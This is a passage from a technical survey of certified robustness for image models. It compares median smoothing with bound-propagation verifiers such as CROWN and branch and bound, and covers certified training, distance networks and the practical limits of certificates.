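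This does not mean that l2 guarantees shrink with dimension at a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the certified l2 radius, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing most of the noise. The bound holds for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension.

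### What large noise leaves of a picture

Noise with a standard deviation larger than the brightness range makes individual pixels unreadable. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information in high-dimensional images. Yang and colleagues object that a lower limit on the noise does not directly show that the smoothed classifier must fail.

Such noise hides fine detail but can leave a coarse version of the scene intact. For example, averaging the detector's photograph over blocks of 13 by 13 pixels gives a picture of 32 by 32. Averaging 169 pixels divides the noise level by 13, so σ = 3.25 in the large picture becomes σ = 0.25 in the small one. The small picture may be enough to recognise a cat, but not to place the edge of a distant pedestrian to within a few pixels.

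The assumption that Yang and colleagues call "very mild" is therefore stricter than it looks. Two photographs that differ in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, have an l-infinity distance of 1, so the assumption requires smoothing to keep them distinguishable. A classifier that works from block averages violates the assumption, although it may still label most photographs correctly.

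Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels across and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against l-infinity radius were similar for all three sizes, because the enlarged images repeat the same information and tolerate more noise. Real high-resolution tasks, however, usually need the extra detail. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the share of noisy copies with the winning label was not much higher on ImageNet, so the l-infinity radius fell by almost the factor of seven that the difference in dimensions implies.

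### Medians face the same barrier

The three theorems concern labels, but they also apply to medians. Any two-class classifier becomes a numerical predictor if it returns 0 for one class and 1 for the other. A certificate that the median stays at 0 then also certifies that the majority vote stays the same. If a smoothing method could certify medians of arbitrary predictors beyond the barrier, it could also certify votes beyond it, which the theorems rule out.

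A median certificate can use the whole output distribution F instead of one label's probability, but the sum argument of Kumar and colleagues still applies. If a predictor depends only on the sum of its inputs, never decreases as the sum rises, and has the output distribution F at the clean input, then raising every input by r moves its median to at least the 1 − σ²/(2r²d) percentile of F. For the detector at σ = 0.25 and r = 1/255, this is the 99.6th percentile. With any symmetric, independent noise, the certified interval must therefore contain at least 99% of the noisy outputs.

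Rekavandi and colleagues also divide the l2 radius by √d to get the l-infinity radius for their certificates based on an accepted output range. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a method could avoid the barrier by using relations among more than two labels. Median smoothing could not use this approach, because each threshold on the output creates only two classes, above and below.

### More information or fewer dimensions

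The barriers apply to methods that use only how often each output occurs under noise. A certificate that also takes into account which inputs the predictor uses could be tighter, as the linear examples show. The gradient of the smoothed predictor contains some of this information, but certifying against l-infinity attacks requires the sum of its absolute entries, not just its Euclidean length, and that sum is impractical to estimate for an image. Yang and colleagues mention a method that computes many more statistics of the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower.

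Reducing the number of dimensions is more practical. If the system averages the photograph down to 32 by 32 before adding the noise, no block average can change by more than r. The change to the small picture then has an l2 length of at most r√3,072, so covering r = 1/255 takes a budget of 0.22 instead of 2.83. At σ = 0.25, this gives ε/σ = 0.87, for which 2,000 runs are easily enough. However, the detector has to find its objects in the small picture.

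Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the input's dimension with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) takes this approach and smooths in a low-dimensional space, so that an attacker cannot exploit features that vary little in the data. Unlike averaging, a learned encoder can amplify a perturbation, so a proof also needs a bound on how much the encoder amplifies any allowed perturbation.

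Adaptive smoothing chooses the dimensions separately for each picture. It takes a first, very noisy look at the picture, uses only that to decide which k pixels matter, and takes a second look at those pixels with less noise. The two looks combine in the same way as the camera and LiDAR in *COMMIT*. With noise levels σ₁ and σ₂,

√(r²d/σ₁² + r²k/σ₂²)

takes the place of ε/σ. Suppose the second look keeps a ninth of the pixels. Compared with ordinary smoothing at noise level σ, the method can use 2σ for the first look and only 0.38σ for the second with the same guarantee. The gain disappears if the task needs most of the picture.

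The Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues replaces most noisy runs with an approximation, but it doesn't avoid the barrier either. Their theory covers only l2, and the approximation can differ greatly from real noisy runs, so their l-infinity curves for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't establish a guarantee for the smoothed classifier. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the largest possible l-infinity radius is about 4.4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6/255 on ImageNet, even if every sample agrees.

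### Certified accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

In 2020, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on clean images. They trained the classifier to resist l2 perturbations of length 0.435, which corresponds to 2/255, and divided its certified l2 radius by √d. At their noise level of 0.12, the classifier must assign the same label to more than 99.98% of an image's noisy copies to certify it.

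At 8/255 the results were much lower. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, list 24.0% for the method of Salman and colleagues and 25.2% for a later smoothing method. These figures are now history. More recent l2 results convert directly, and the table sets some of them beside the older ones:

| Data set and method | l2 radius | l-infinity budget covered | Certified accuracy |
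|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues, 2020 | 0.43 | 2/255 | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, the two methods listed in 2021 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 24.0% and 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of noise-trained networks, from a 2026 comparison | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 48.4% |
| Same ensemble | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 74% |
| Same method | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 64% |

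The ensemble figures come from Lin and colleagues, who tested the ensemble at σ = 0.5. That noise level suits larger radii, which helps explain why the ensemble certifies less than the 2020 classifier does near 2/255. On ImageNet, the accuracy is high, but the budgets are smaller than one brightness step.

In the 2021 comparison, smoothing had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. But at 8/255 it was well behind both Zhang and colleagues' own network, which certified 40.1%, and the best bound-propagation methods, which certified about 35%.

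## Certifying l-infinity perturbations by bound propagation

The methods that beat smoothing at 8/255 use bound propagation, which needs no noisy copies of the input. Bound propagation starts from the range of values an attacker can give each input number and works out, layer by layer, which values each number inside the network could take. At the last layer, this gives an interval for every output coordinate. Median smoothing also gives one interval per coordinate, but intervals from bound propagation apply to the base predictor itself and have no failure probability.

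### Interval bound propagation

Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear step. The most common nonlinear step is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Take a small network with two inputs and two outputs:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂),

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂.

At the input (1, 0), the outputs are 2 and 0. For an l-infinity budget of 0.1, interval bound propagation takes three steps:

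1. The input x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2. These values are positive, so relu does not change them.
3. The sum y₁ therefore lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and the difference y₂ between −0.4 and 0.4.

These intervals are valid but twice as wide as necessary, because interval bound propagation tracks each neuron's range but not how the neurons depend on each other. Both relus receive positive numbers, so y₁ is 2x₁ and y₂ is 2x₂, and the true ranges are 1.8 to 2.2 and −0.2 to 0.2. For y₁ to reach 2.4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1.2, which requires x₂ to be 0.1 and −0.1 at the same time.

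A weighted sum with weights W turns interval half-widths ρ into |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Tracking the centres and half-widths takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the excess width grows with depth. If three copies of the small network are connected in sequence, the first output of the last copy has a true range of 7.2 to 8.8, while interval bound propagation gives 1.6 to 14.4.

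### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this excess by carrying formulas instead of numbers through the network. It bounds each relu from above and below by a straight line, then substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that a relu whose input cannot change sign is already a straight line. In the example, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ hold exactly. Substituting them into y₁ cancels x₂ and leaves 2x₁, so CROWN finds the exact range of 1.8 to 2.2.

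Median smoothing gives the same interval for an l2 budget of 0.1 if the noise is small. At σ = 0.1, the nearest input at which a relu switches off is seven standard deviations away, so practically every noisy copy falls where the network is linear. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus ε‖a‖. Here a = (2, 0), which gives 2 ± 0.2 before the margin for sampling error. To cover the l-infinity budget of 0.1, the l2 budget has to grow by the factor √d, here √2:

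| Method | Budget | Interval for y₁ | Interval for y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | l-infinity, 0.1 | 1.6 to 2.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| CROWN (exact here) | l-infinity, 0.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Median smoothing, small noise | l2, 0.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Median smoothing, small noise | l-infinity, 0.1 | 1.72 to 2.28 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

CROWN is no longer exact when a relu can switch between on and off. At the input (0.1, 0), again with a budget of 0.1, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The best upper line for a relu with input z on this range is 0.75z + 0.075, which joins the relu's two end points. Adding the upper lines for h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.15, which is at most 0.45. The true maximum is 0.4, and interval bound propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6.

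Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for such a relu. CROWN uses a fixed rule that minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. Here the rule gives a slope of 1 and an upper bound of 0.25 for y₂. A later version, alpha-CROWN, searches for the slope (the alpha in its name) that gives the best final bound. It finds a slope of 0.75, which lowers the bound to 0.225. The true maximum is 0.2.

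### Branch and bound

To close the remaining gap, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Suppose the user needs to know whether y₁ can exceed 0.42 at the input (0.1, 0). CROWN's bound of 0.45 leaves this open, so the verifier considers the two states of the first relu separately:

- If the first relu is off, y₁ equals h₂, which is at most 0.3.
- If it is on, the bound is still 0.45, so the verifier splits on the second relu too. With both on, y₁ = 2x₁ is at most 0.4. With only the first on, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.3.

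So the answer is no. Each case also restricts the inputs, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses such restrictions to tighten the ranges of other neurons. For example, when the first relu is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so x₁ is at most 0.1 and x₂ is at most 0. This lowers the bound on h₂ from 0.3 to 0.2.

Branch and bound always finds the answer given enough time, but n undecided relus can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Verifiers rely on good bounds to settle most cases early. The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines alpha-CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors. It came first among 13 tools in an annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

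Such a proof has no failure probability, but it depends on the software being correct. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes 100 artificial problems with known answers to expose bugs. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. An output extremely close to a limit could therefore end up on the wrong side of it.

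Unlike median smoothing, a branch-and-bound verifier has to search separately for the highest and lowest value of each numerical output, so a model with 24 outputs needs 48 searches.

### Certified training

Most networks are too hard to verify as they stand, even those that resist attacks well. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The network classified about 73% of test images correctly under a strong set of attacks, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 within 600 seconds per image. The network may be robust on many of the others, but the verifier could not prove it in time.

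Certified training makes the network easier to verify. For each training image, it propagates bounds through the network and penalises the worst case they allow, in which the correct label gets its lowest possible score and the other labels get their highest. Surprisingly, loose interval bounds work better for this than tighter linear ones. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of the interval bounds, since tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes training harder.

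Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network so much that it loses accuracy on clean images. Current methods mix two penalties:

loss = w × (loss at the worst scores the bounds allow) + (1 − w) × (loss on an adversarial example).

The first term overestimates the true worst case and the second underestimates it. Lowering w raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but below some value of w the network becomes too hard to verify and certified accuracy collapses. Another approach, SABR, propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full range of perturbations. These shortcuts do not weaken the final certificate, because the verifier still checks the full range after training.

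Two methods from 2026 add a teacher network that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma trains the new network to produce internal features close to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the new network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and includes two designs that need no bound propagation.

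| Method | Clean accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only (500 images for certification) | 88.2% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| Interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Mixed loss | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Mixed loss and teacher's features (De Palma) | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
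| Mixed loss and teacher's probabilities (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Mixed loss, networks from the 2026 contest (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| L-infinity distance network (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | – | 40.1% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by ten percentage points over training on interval bounds alone, but at 8/255 it has barely changed. When De Palma repeated the training six times, the average at 8/255 had a margin of error of about half a point, as large as most of the differences between methods.

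Some of the apparent progress also came from uneven tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods with the same search procedure and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were much smaller than reported, especially for larger budgets, and that no method was best everywhere. SABR tended to do better when clean accuracy was the priority, and the mixed loss tended to do better when certified accuracy was. Careful tuning alone can make a considerable difference. For example, the contest networks use the same mixed loss as the earlier result of 64.4%, but have higher clean and certified accuracy at 2/255.

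Verification time now limits these certified accuracies. For the network with 66.0% certified accuracy, the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of test images after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version had a clean accuracy of 85.4% but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. Another 14.3% of its images were unresolved, so it could be the more robust of the two. Those 1,433 images alone took more than 16 days of computing time.

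### L-infinity distance networks

One can also build a network whose outputs cannot move far under an l-infinity perturbation. In an l-infinity distance network, each neuron stores a list of weights w and an offset b, and returns

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input and its weight, plus the offset. If no input moves by more than r, this largest difference cannot change by more than r either. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the same limit holds for every layer. Each final output therefore has a certified interval of plus or minus r around its value, however deep the network is, and the certificate takes a single run. For a classifier, the label is safe if its score leads every other score by more than 2r, since the winner can fall by r while a rival rises by r.

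Such networks are hard to train because only one input determines the largest difference, so a training step provides information about just one of a neuron's weights. Earlier work had replaced the l-infinity distance with an lₚ distance, which depends on all inputs, and raised p from 8 to 1,000 during training. Zhang and colleagues found that this smoother distance breaks the guarantee early in training, when p is small. In a six-layer network with 5,120 neurons per layer, the output can move about 600 times as far as the input when p = 8, so a penalty on small leads between scores has little meaning at that stage.

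They therefore started with an ordinary classification loss, which only increases the correct label's lead, and gradually shifted to one that requires a lead of a fixed size. This raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.3% to 40.1%. SortNet, a related design, reached 40.4% but is well behind the best ReLU networks at 2/255. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255.

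Some theory supports this. Zhang and colleagues proved that if images with different labels are always more than 2r apart in l-infinity distance, a two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron per training image can certify the whole training set at radius r. It does so by comparing each input with the stored images. They also cite a proof that interval bound propagation cannot do this for any conventional network on a certain set of three points. CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for a radius of 0.106, more than three times 8/255. But certifying the whole training set does not imply good certificates on new images.

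The fixed interval can be a disadvantage for numerical outputs. Predicting a pedestrian's final position from a constant speed, as in the earlier example, can amplify errors in the observed positions 25 times. A distance network could represent this rule only if its outputs were multiplied by 25. A budget of 0.1 metres would then give every output an interval of ±2.5 metres, even outputs that barely change with the input.

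### Bounding boxes and other numerical outputs

The closest counterpart to the certified detector of Chiang and colleagues is the runway detector mentioned earlier. A camera on a landing aircraft photographs the runway, and a small network returns the four edges of one bounding box. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses interval bound propagation or CROWN to compute an interval for each edge, then computes the lowest overlap with the true box that these intervals allow.

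In the second step, ordinary interval arithmetic can give a much looser bound than necessary. In the earlier example, the true box was 100 pixels square and each edge of the predicted box could move by eight pixels, so the shared area is at least 7,056 square pixels and the predicted box's area is at most 13,456. Interval arithmetic combines these two extremes, although no single box has both, and gives an overlap of at least 7,056/(10,000 + 13,456 − 7,056) = 0.43. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues instead check the 16 extreme boxes, which gives the exact minimum of 0.71, above the usual threshold of 0.5.

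Huang and colleagues also use intervals to bound the overlap, but each median-smoothing interval can fail, so they divide the permitted failure probability among all the angle steps they check. This division is unnecessary for intervals from bound propagation.

The networks were small, with three convolutional layers for the runway detector and two for a second task, locating handwritten digits. Each test used 40 images, and the noise could change a pixel value by at most 0.002, about half a brightness step. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also allowed changes in brightness and contrast. Since the network always returns one box, they did not have to match boxes between inputs.

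A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a model closer to a general-purpose detector, a reduced YOLOv2 that takes 52 by 52 pixel images and proposes 845 boxes. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence. This is easier than bounding the edges of a particular box, and a proof does not rule out extra boxes.

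When a model has only a few inputs, bound propagation can go beyond small perturbations. One long-standing benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft's positions and movements, and five output scores, one for each possible turn. Another benchmark contains safety certificates for controllers with two to six inputs. There the verifier must prove a property for every state within the permitted range, whereas median smoothing certifies only the neighbourhood of one input at a time.

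### Bound propagation with l2 budgets

Linear relaxation also works with an l2 budget. CROWN bounds an output by a linear function of the inputs with weights a, and an l2 perturbation of size at most ε changes this function's value by at most ε‖a‖. In the small network at (1, 0), ε = 0.1 again gives an interval of 1.8 to 2.2 for y₁. This is the same interval as the median's, but it bounds the output of the base predictor.

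The bounds become much looser in larger networks. To draw lines above and below each relu, CROWN needs the range of each relu's input, and treating these ranges separately replaces a ball with the box around it. As with the certified box of medians, the box's corners in n dimensions can be √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. Interval bounds work even less well for l2 budgets on convolutional networks. Zhu and colleagues gave this in 2020 as a reason to keep improving linear relaxation.

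*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the ball's shape. The first layer's weights turn the ball of allowed inputs into a tilted, stretched ellipsoid. The method uses this exact shape, together with the separate ranges, to choose the lines for the relus. Doing this directly would require a slow optimisation over large matrices, so the method uses simpler, stricter conditions that still guarantee a valid bound.

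On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.125, attacks failed on 63.5% of images, so no verifier could certify more than that. Alpha-CROWN certified 0.5% alone and 12.5% with branch and bound. The new method with branch and bound certified 49%, taking 49 seconds per image. The older methods also did poorly on networks trained to limit how much they amplify perturbations. On the largest of these, with a budget of 0.031, alpha-CROWN certified 2.5% of images and the new method certified 70.5%, while attacks failed on 72.5%.

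In 2020, Blum and colleagues used smoothing to certify 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.43. The bound propagation method alpha-CROWN, published in 2021, certified 0.5% at less than a third of that radius. The networks differ, and alpha-CROWN would have done better on one trained for it. In 2026, bound propagation gives useful l2 certificates for networks without special training for verification, but it certifies 49% at a radius of 0.125, still below the 62.6% that smoothing certified at 0.43. For ImageNet-sized images, the l2 certificates without a failure probability come from networks such as *LipNeXt*, which are designed to limit how much their outputs can change.

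### Choosing between the two approaches

Certified accuracies for l2 and l-infinity perturbations measure robustness to different sets of changes, so one cannot rank the two approaches by comparing them directly. The smoothed classifier of Blum and colleagues withstands any l2 perturbation up to 0.43, which could change a single colour value by 55 times as much as an l-infinity budget of 2/255 allows. However, an l-infinity certificate at 2/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.008. The same problem arises for detectors. Changing every value of a runway photograph by 0.002 gives an l2 length of 0.89, well beyond the budget of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues used. But their budget allows an attacker to change one value by 0.36, which is 180 times 0.002.

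The choice also depends on the model. Cullen and colleagues note that bound-based methods usually require a different training procedure, support only certain layer types, and need more time and memory as the network grows. Smoothing changes only the steps before the network's input and after its output. The fastest bound propagation methods can handle networks with millions of neurons, according to Chiu and colleagues, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. The best certified results on CIFAR-10 come from seven-layer networks.

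| | Bound propagation | L-infinity distance network | Median smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model certified | Base predictor | Base predictor | Smoothed predictor |
| Natural threat model | L-infinity; l2 with looser bounds | L-infinity | L2 |
| Guarantee | Certain, apart from rounding and software errors | Certain, apart from rounding and software errors | Each bound fails with probability at most η |
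| Access needed | Weights and supported layer types; usually special training | A new network, trained from scratch | Outputs only |
| Network size reached | Millions of neurons for fast bounds; mostly small image networks for strong certificates | Six layers of 5,120 neurons | Any network that one can run thousands of times, including large detectors and ImageNet classifiers |
| Cost per input | About two runs for interval bounds; from seconds to over 1,000 seconds for branch and bound | One run | Typically 2,000 runs |
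| Interval per output coordinate | Yes, but often loose without special training | Yes, always the output ± r | Yes, from two order statistics |
| Joint statements about outputs | All intervals hold together; linear relaxation can also bound sums and differences directly | All intervals hold together | All m intervals hold together, except with probability at most 2mη; sums and differences need their own medians |

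## What a certified interval does not tell you

Median smoothing and bound propagation both limit how far a prediction can move when the input changes, but the prediction can still be far from the true value.

### Stability without accuracy

A depth estimator that returns five metres for every pixel of every photograph is useless, yet all its certified intervals have width zero. Cullen and colleagues give a similar example for classification, in which a classifier returns the same label with probability 0.75 on any input. At σ = 0.25, its certified radius is 0.17 at every input.

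A good model can also be stable and wrong on a particular photograph. Suppose an object's left edge is at pixel 260, but the detector mistakes the edge of a shadow for it and returns positions around 208 on the noisy copies. The certified interval of 199.8–216.2 is valid even though the true edge lies 44 pixels outside it. A certified interval is not a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the true value in a stated share of cases.

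Measuring accuracy under attack requires test data with known answers, so that one can count the cases in which the whole certified interval lies within a chosen tolerance of the true value. For labels, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget, provided the attack does not change the correct answer. The same argument works for intervals. If 70% of 5,000 test photographs pass, at least 67.4% of new photographs from the same source would also pass, with 99.9% confidence, apart from failures of the intervals themselves. The constant depth estimator would do badly on this measure. The result is an average over many photographs, so it does not show which individual predictions are right.

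The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed prediction, which can be less accurate than the base predictor's. The earlier detector puts the edge at 416 on 1% of the noisy copies and close to 208 on the rest. If an attacker finds an input near the photograph where the detector returns 416, its output moves by about 208 pixels, while the median stays close to 208. A system that computes the interval from noisy runs but acts on a single run without noise therefore has no guarantee for the number it uses.

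### When the input may already be altered

The median lemma concerns what an attacker could do to a clean input x. A deployed system receives an input x′, which may be x or an altered version of it, and has to compute the interval at x′. One might object that if x′ has been altered, a guarantee about the inputs around it is worthless.

The guarantee is still useful because distance is symmetric:

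1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ shorter than ε, so x′ = x + δ.
2. Applied at x′, the median lemma gives an interval that contains the smoothed prediction for every input less than ε away from x′.
3. The clean input is x′ − δ, and −δ has the same length as δ, so x is one of these inputs.
4. The interval computed at x′ therefore contains the smoothed prediction for x.

In the box edge example, an attacker with a budget of ε/σ = 1.44 can push the median from 208 to almost 215.2. If the spread of the outputs stays the same, the exact interval for the altered photograph runs from about 208 to 222.4. The clean prediction of 208 is still inside this interval, but right at its lower end.

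An attacker can also try to make the interval too wide for the system to use. The Lipschitz lemma limits this too, because any exact interval computed at x′ lies between the Φ(−2ε/σ) and Φ(2ε/σ) percentiles at x. For the box edge, these percentiles are 193.6 and 222.4. A designer can estimate these wider limits on clean test data.

Mangal and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for labels. If the system certifies the label of the input it receives, and any attack was within the budget, the system would give the clean input the same label. They consider smoothing too slow to certify every input in a running system. That is currently true of large detectors, but the pedestrian models of Bahari and colleagues needed only 0.10 seconds for 100 runs.

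You cannot tell from the interval whether anyone altered the input. The procedure uses only x′, and a genuine photograph could have the same pixel values. A left edge at 212 might be the correct reading of an untouched photograph, or an attacker might have moved the reading there from 208.

Someone who sees only a certified label will find it hard to tell whether the input was clean or altered. According to *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), if the label has a certified radius R with failure probability η, that person can distinguish the input from any neighbour within R with an advantage of at most η/2 over guessing. The paper uses this bound to protect the privacy of the people whose data a model processes.

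### Large changes that look natural

The symmetry argument fails if the perturbation exceeds the budget, and a perturbation can far exceed the budget without looking suspicious. Brightening the detector's 416-by-416-pixel photograph by ten steps out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 28, almost 80 times the budget of 0.36.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for smooth changes of this kind that would give an image both a wrong label and a strong certificate. They succeeded against randomized smoothing and also attacked a method based on bound propagation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 1.0 the altered images averaged 0.64, compared with 1.04 for the originals. They tried only ten of the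 999 wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

These certificates are often called spoofed, but as Ghiasi and colleagues point out, they are technically correct because no small change to the altered image would change its wrong label. A large radius is therefore poor evidence that a label is right. More recently, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues tried to achieve the same result with imperceptible changes by concentrating them in parts of the image.

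The experiments used classifiers, but the median lemma does not protect against changes outside the budget either. If such a change makes a detector place the box edge near 300 on almost every noisy copy, the certified interval will be narrow and centred on 300.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their central theorem is that a certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so it does not show whether anyone attacked the input. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives users information they can reliably act on.

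The best reply is the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which implies that the system does not need to detect an attack within the budget, because such an attack does not change the certified label. The theorem of Cullen and colleagues matters for attacks beyond the budget and for inputs that the model gets wrong anyway. Both points carry over to intervals, with two differences. An attack within the budget leaves a certified label unchanged but may move a median by several pixels. Median smoothing also gives an interval for almost every input, so the warning sign is a wide interval instead of a missing certificate.

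Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates help attackers. They rely on *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used certified radii to guide an attack. The radius at each step shows which nearby changes cannot succeed, so the search can skip them. Once the label has changed, the radius around the altered image shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original without losing the wrong label. This method found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

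None of this breaks a valid certificate, since every successful perturbation lies outside the certified radius. The 2023 paper recommends keeping certificates confidential. Keeping them secret would hinder an outsider, but the threat model for median smoothing already allows an attacker who knows the whole model and can compute the certificates. An attacker could likewise use intervals to skip perturbations that cannot move a box edge past a chosen limit.

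A third argument, about the choice of norm, is that an attacker does not have to respect an l2 budget and can rotate an object or change the lighting instead. This applies fully to intervals. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small perturbations is a minimal requirement, because a model that fails there is unsafe against stronger attackers too. They add that nobody can formally define all the changes that leave an image's meaning intact, and that an attacker could fool a neural network trained to judge this. One can certify particular transformations, as *COMMIT* does for the angle of a car, but this answers the argument only for the transformations someone has thought to include.

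Cullen and colleagues also point out that a radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know how far apart typical inputs are. Intervals are easier to interpret because their ends are in pixels or metres, which a user can compare with a safety margin. But the perturbation budget each interval assumes is as hard to interpret as a radius.

Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the false confidence could outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how people behave, and they support the concern mainly by analogy with data privacy, where strong formal promises can become advertising. Intervals add a similar risk, since a user may mistake a certified interval for a range that probably contains the true value.

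### Rounding errors

Cullen and colleagues also call for secure code, because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for a program. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate.

In one example, the input is a single number. The base predictor subtracts 0.82 from it, adds 0.82 back and checks whether the result exactly equals the input. This is almost always true when the input is 0.82 plus noise, but when it is 0 plus noise, rounding changes the last digits more than half the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 runs, the usual binomial bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around 0.82, although the majority vote is different at 0, which is within that radius.

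The proof assumes that the noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap. After rounding, however, the last digits of a noisy number can reveal which input the noise was added to. Median smoothing fails, for example, if the predictor checks those digits and returns 208 when the check succeeds and 0 when it fails. The certified interval at input 0.82 then has width zero for perturbation budgets up to 1.9, but changing the input by 0.82 moves the median from 208 to 0.

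Using the same idea, Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to deceive a regulator. Rounding made no substantial difference for the ordinary networks they tested.

Their repair uses the fact that photographs store brightness in whole steps. The program draws the noisy brightness directly as a whole step, instead of adding noise to a pixel and then rounding. It calculates the probability of each step to as many digits as necessary and uses random integers to choose a step. The result has the same distribution as adding exact Gaussian noise and rounding to the nearest step. This rounding counts as part of the base predictor, and the median lemma holds for any base predictor, so the repair also works for intervals.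 Inputs that are not stored in whole steps, such as a pedestrian's positions, need a more complicated version.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The time per image rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, because the program reused the same noise for every image. Drawing new noise each time took 31.7 seconds. Reuse is acceptable for evaluating a test set, but a deployed system needs fresh noise for every prediction.

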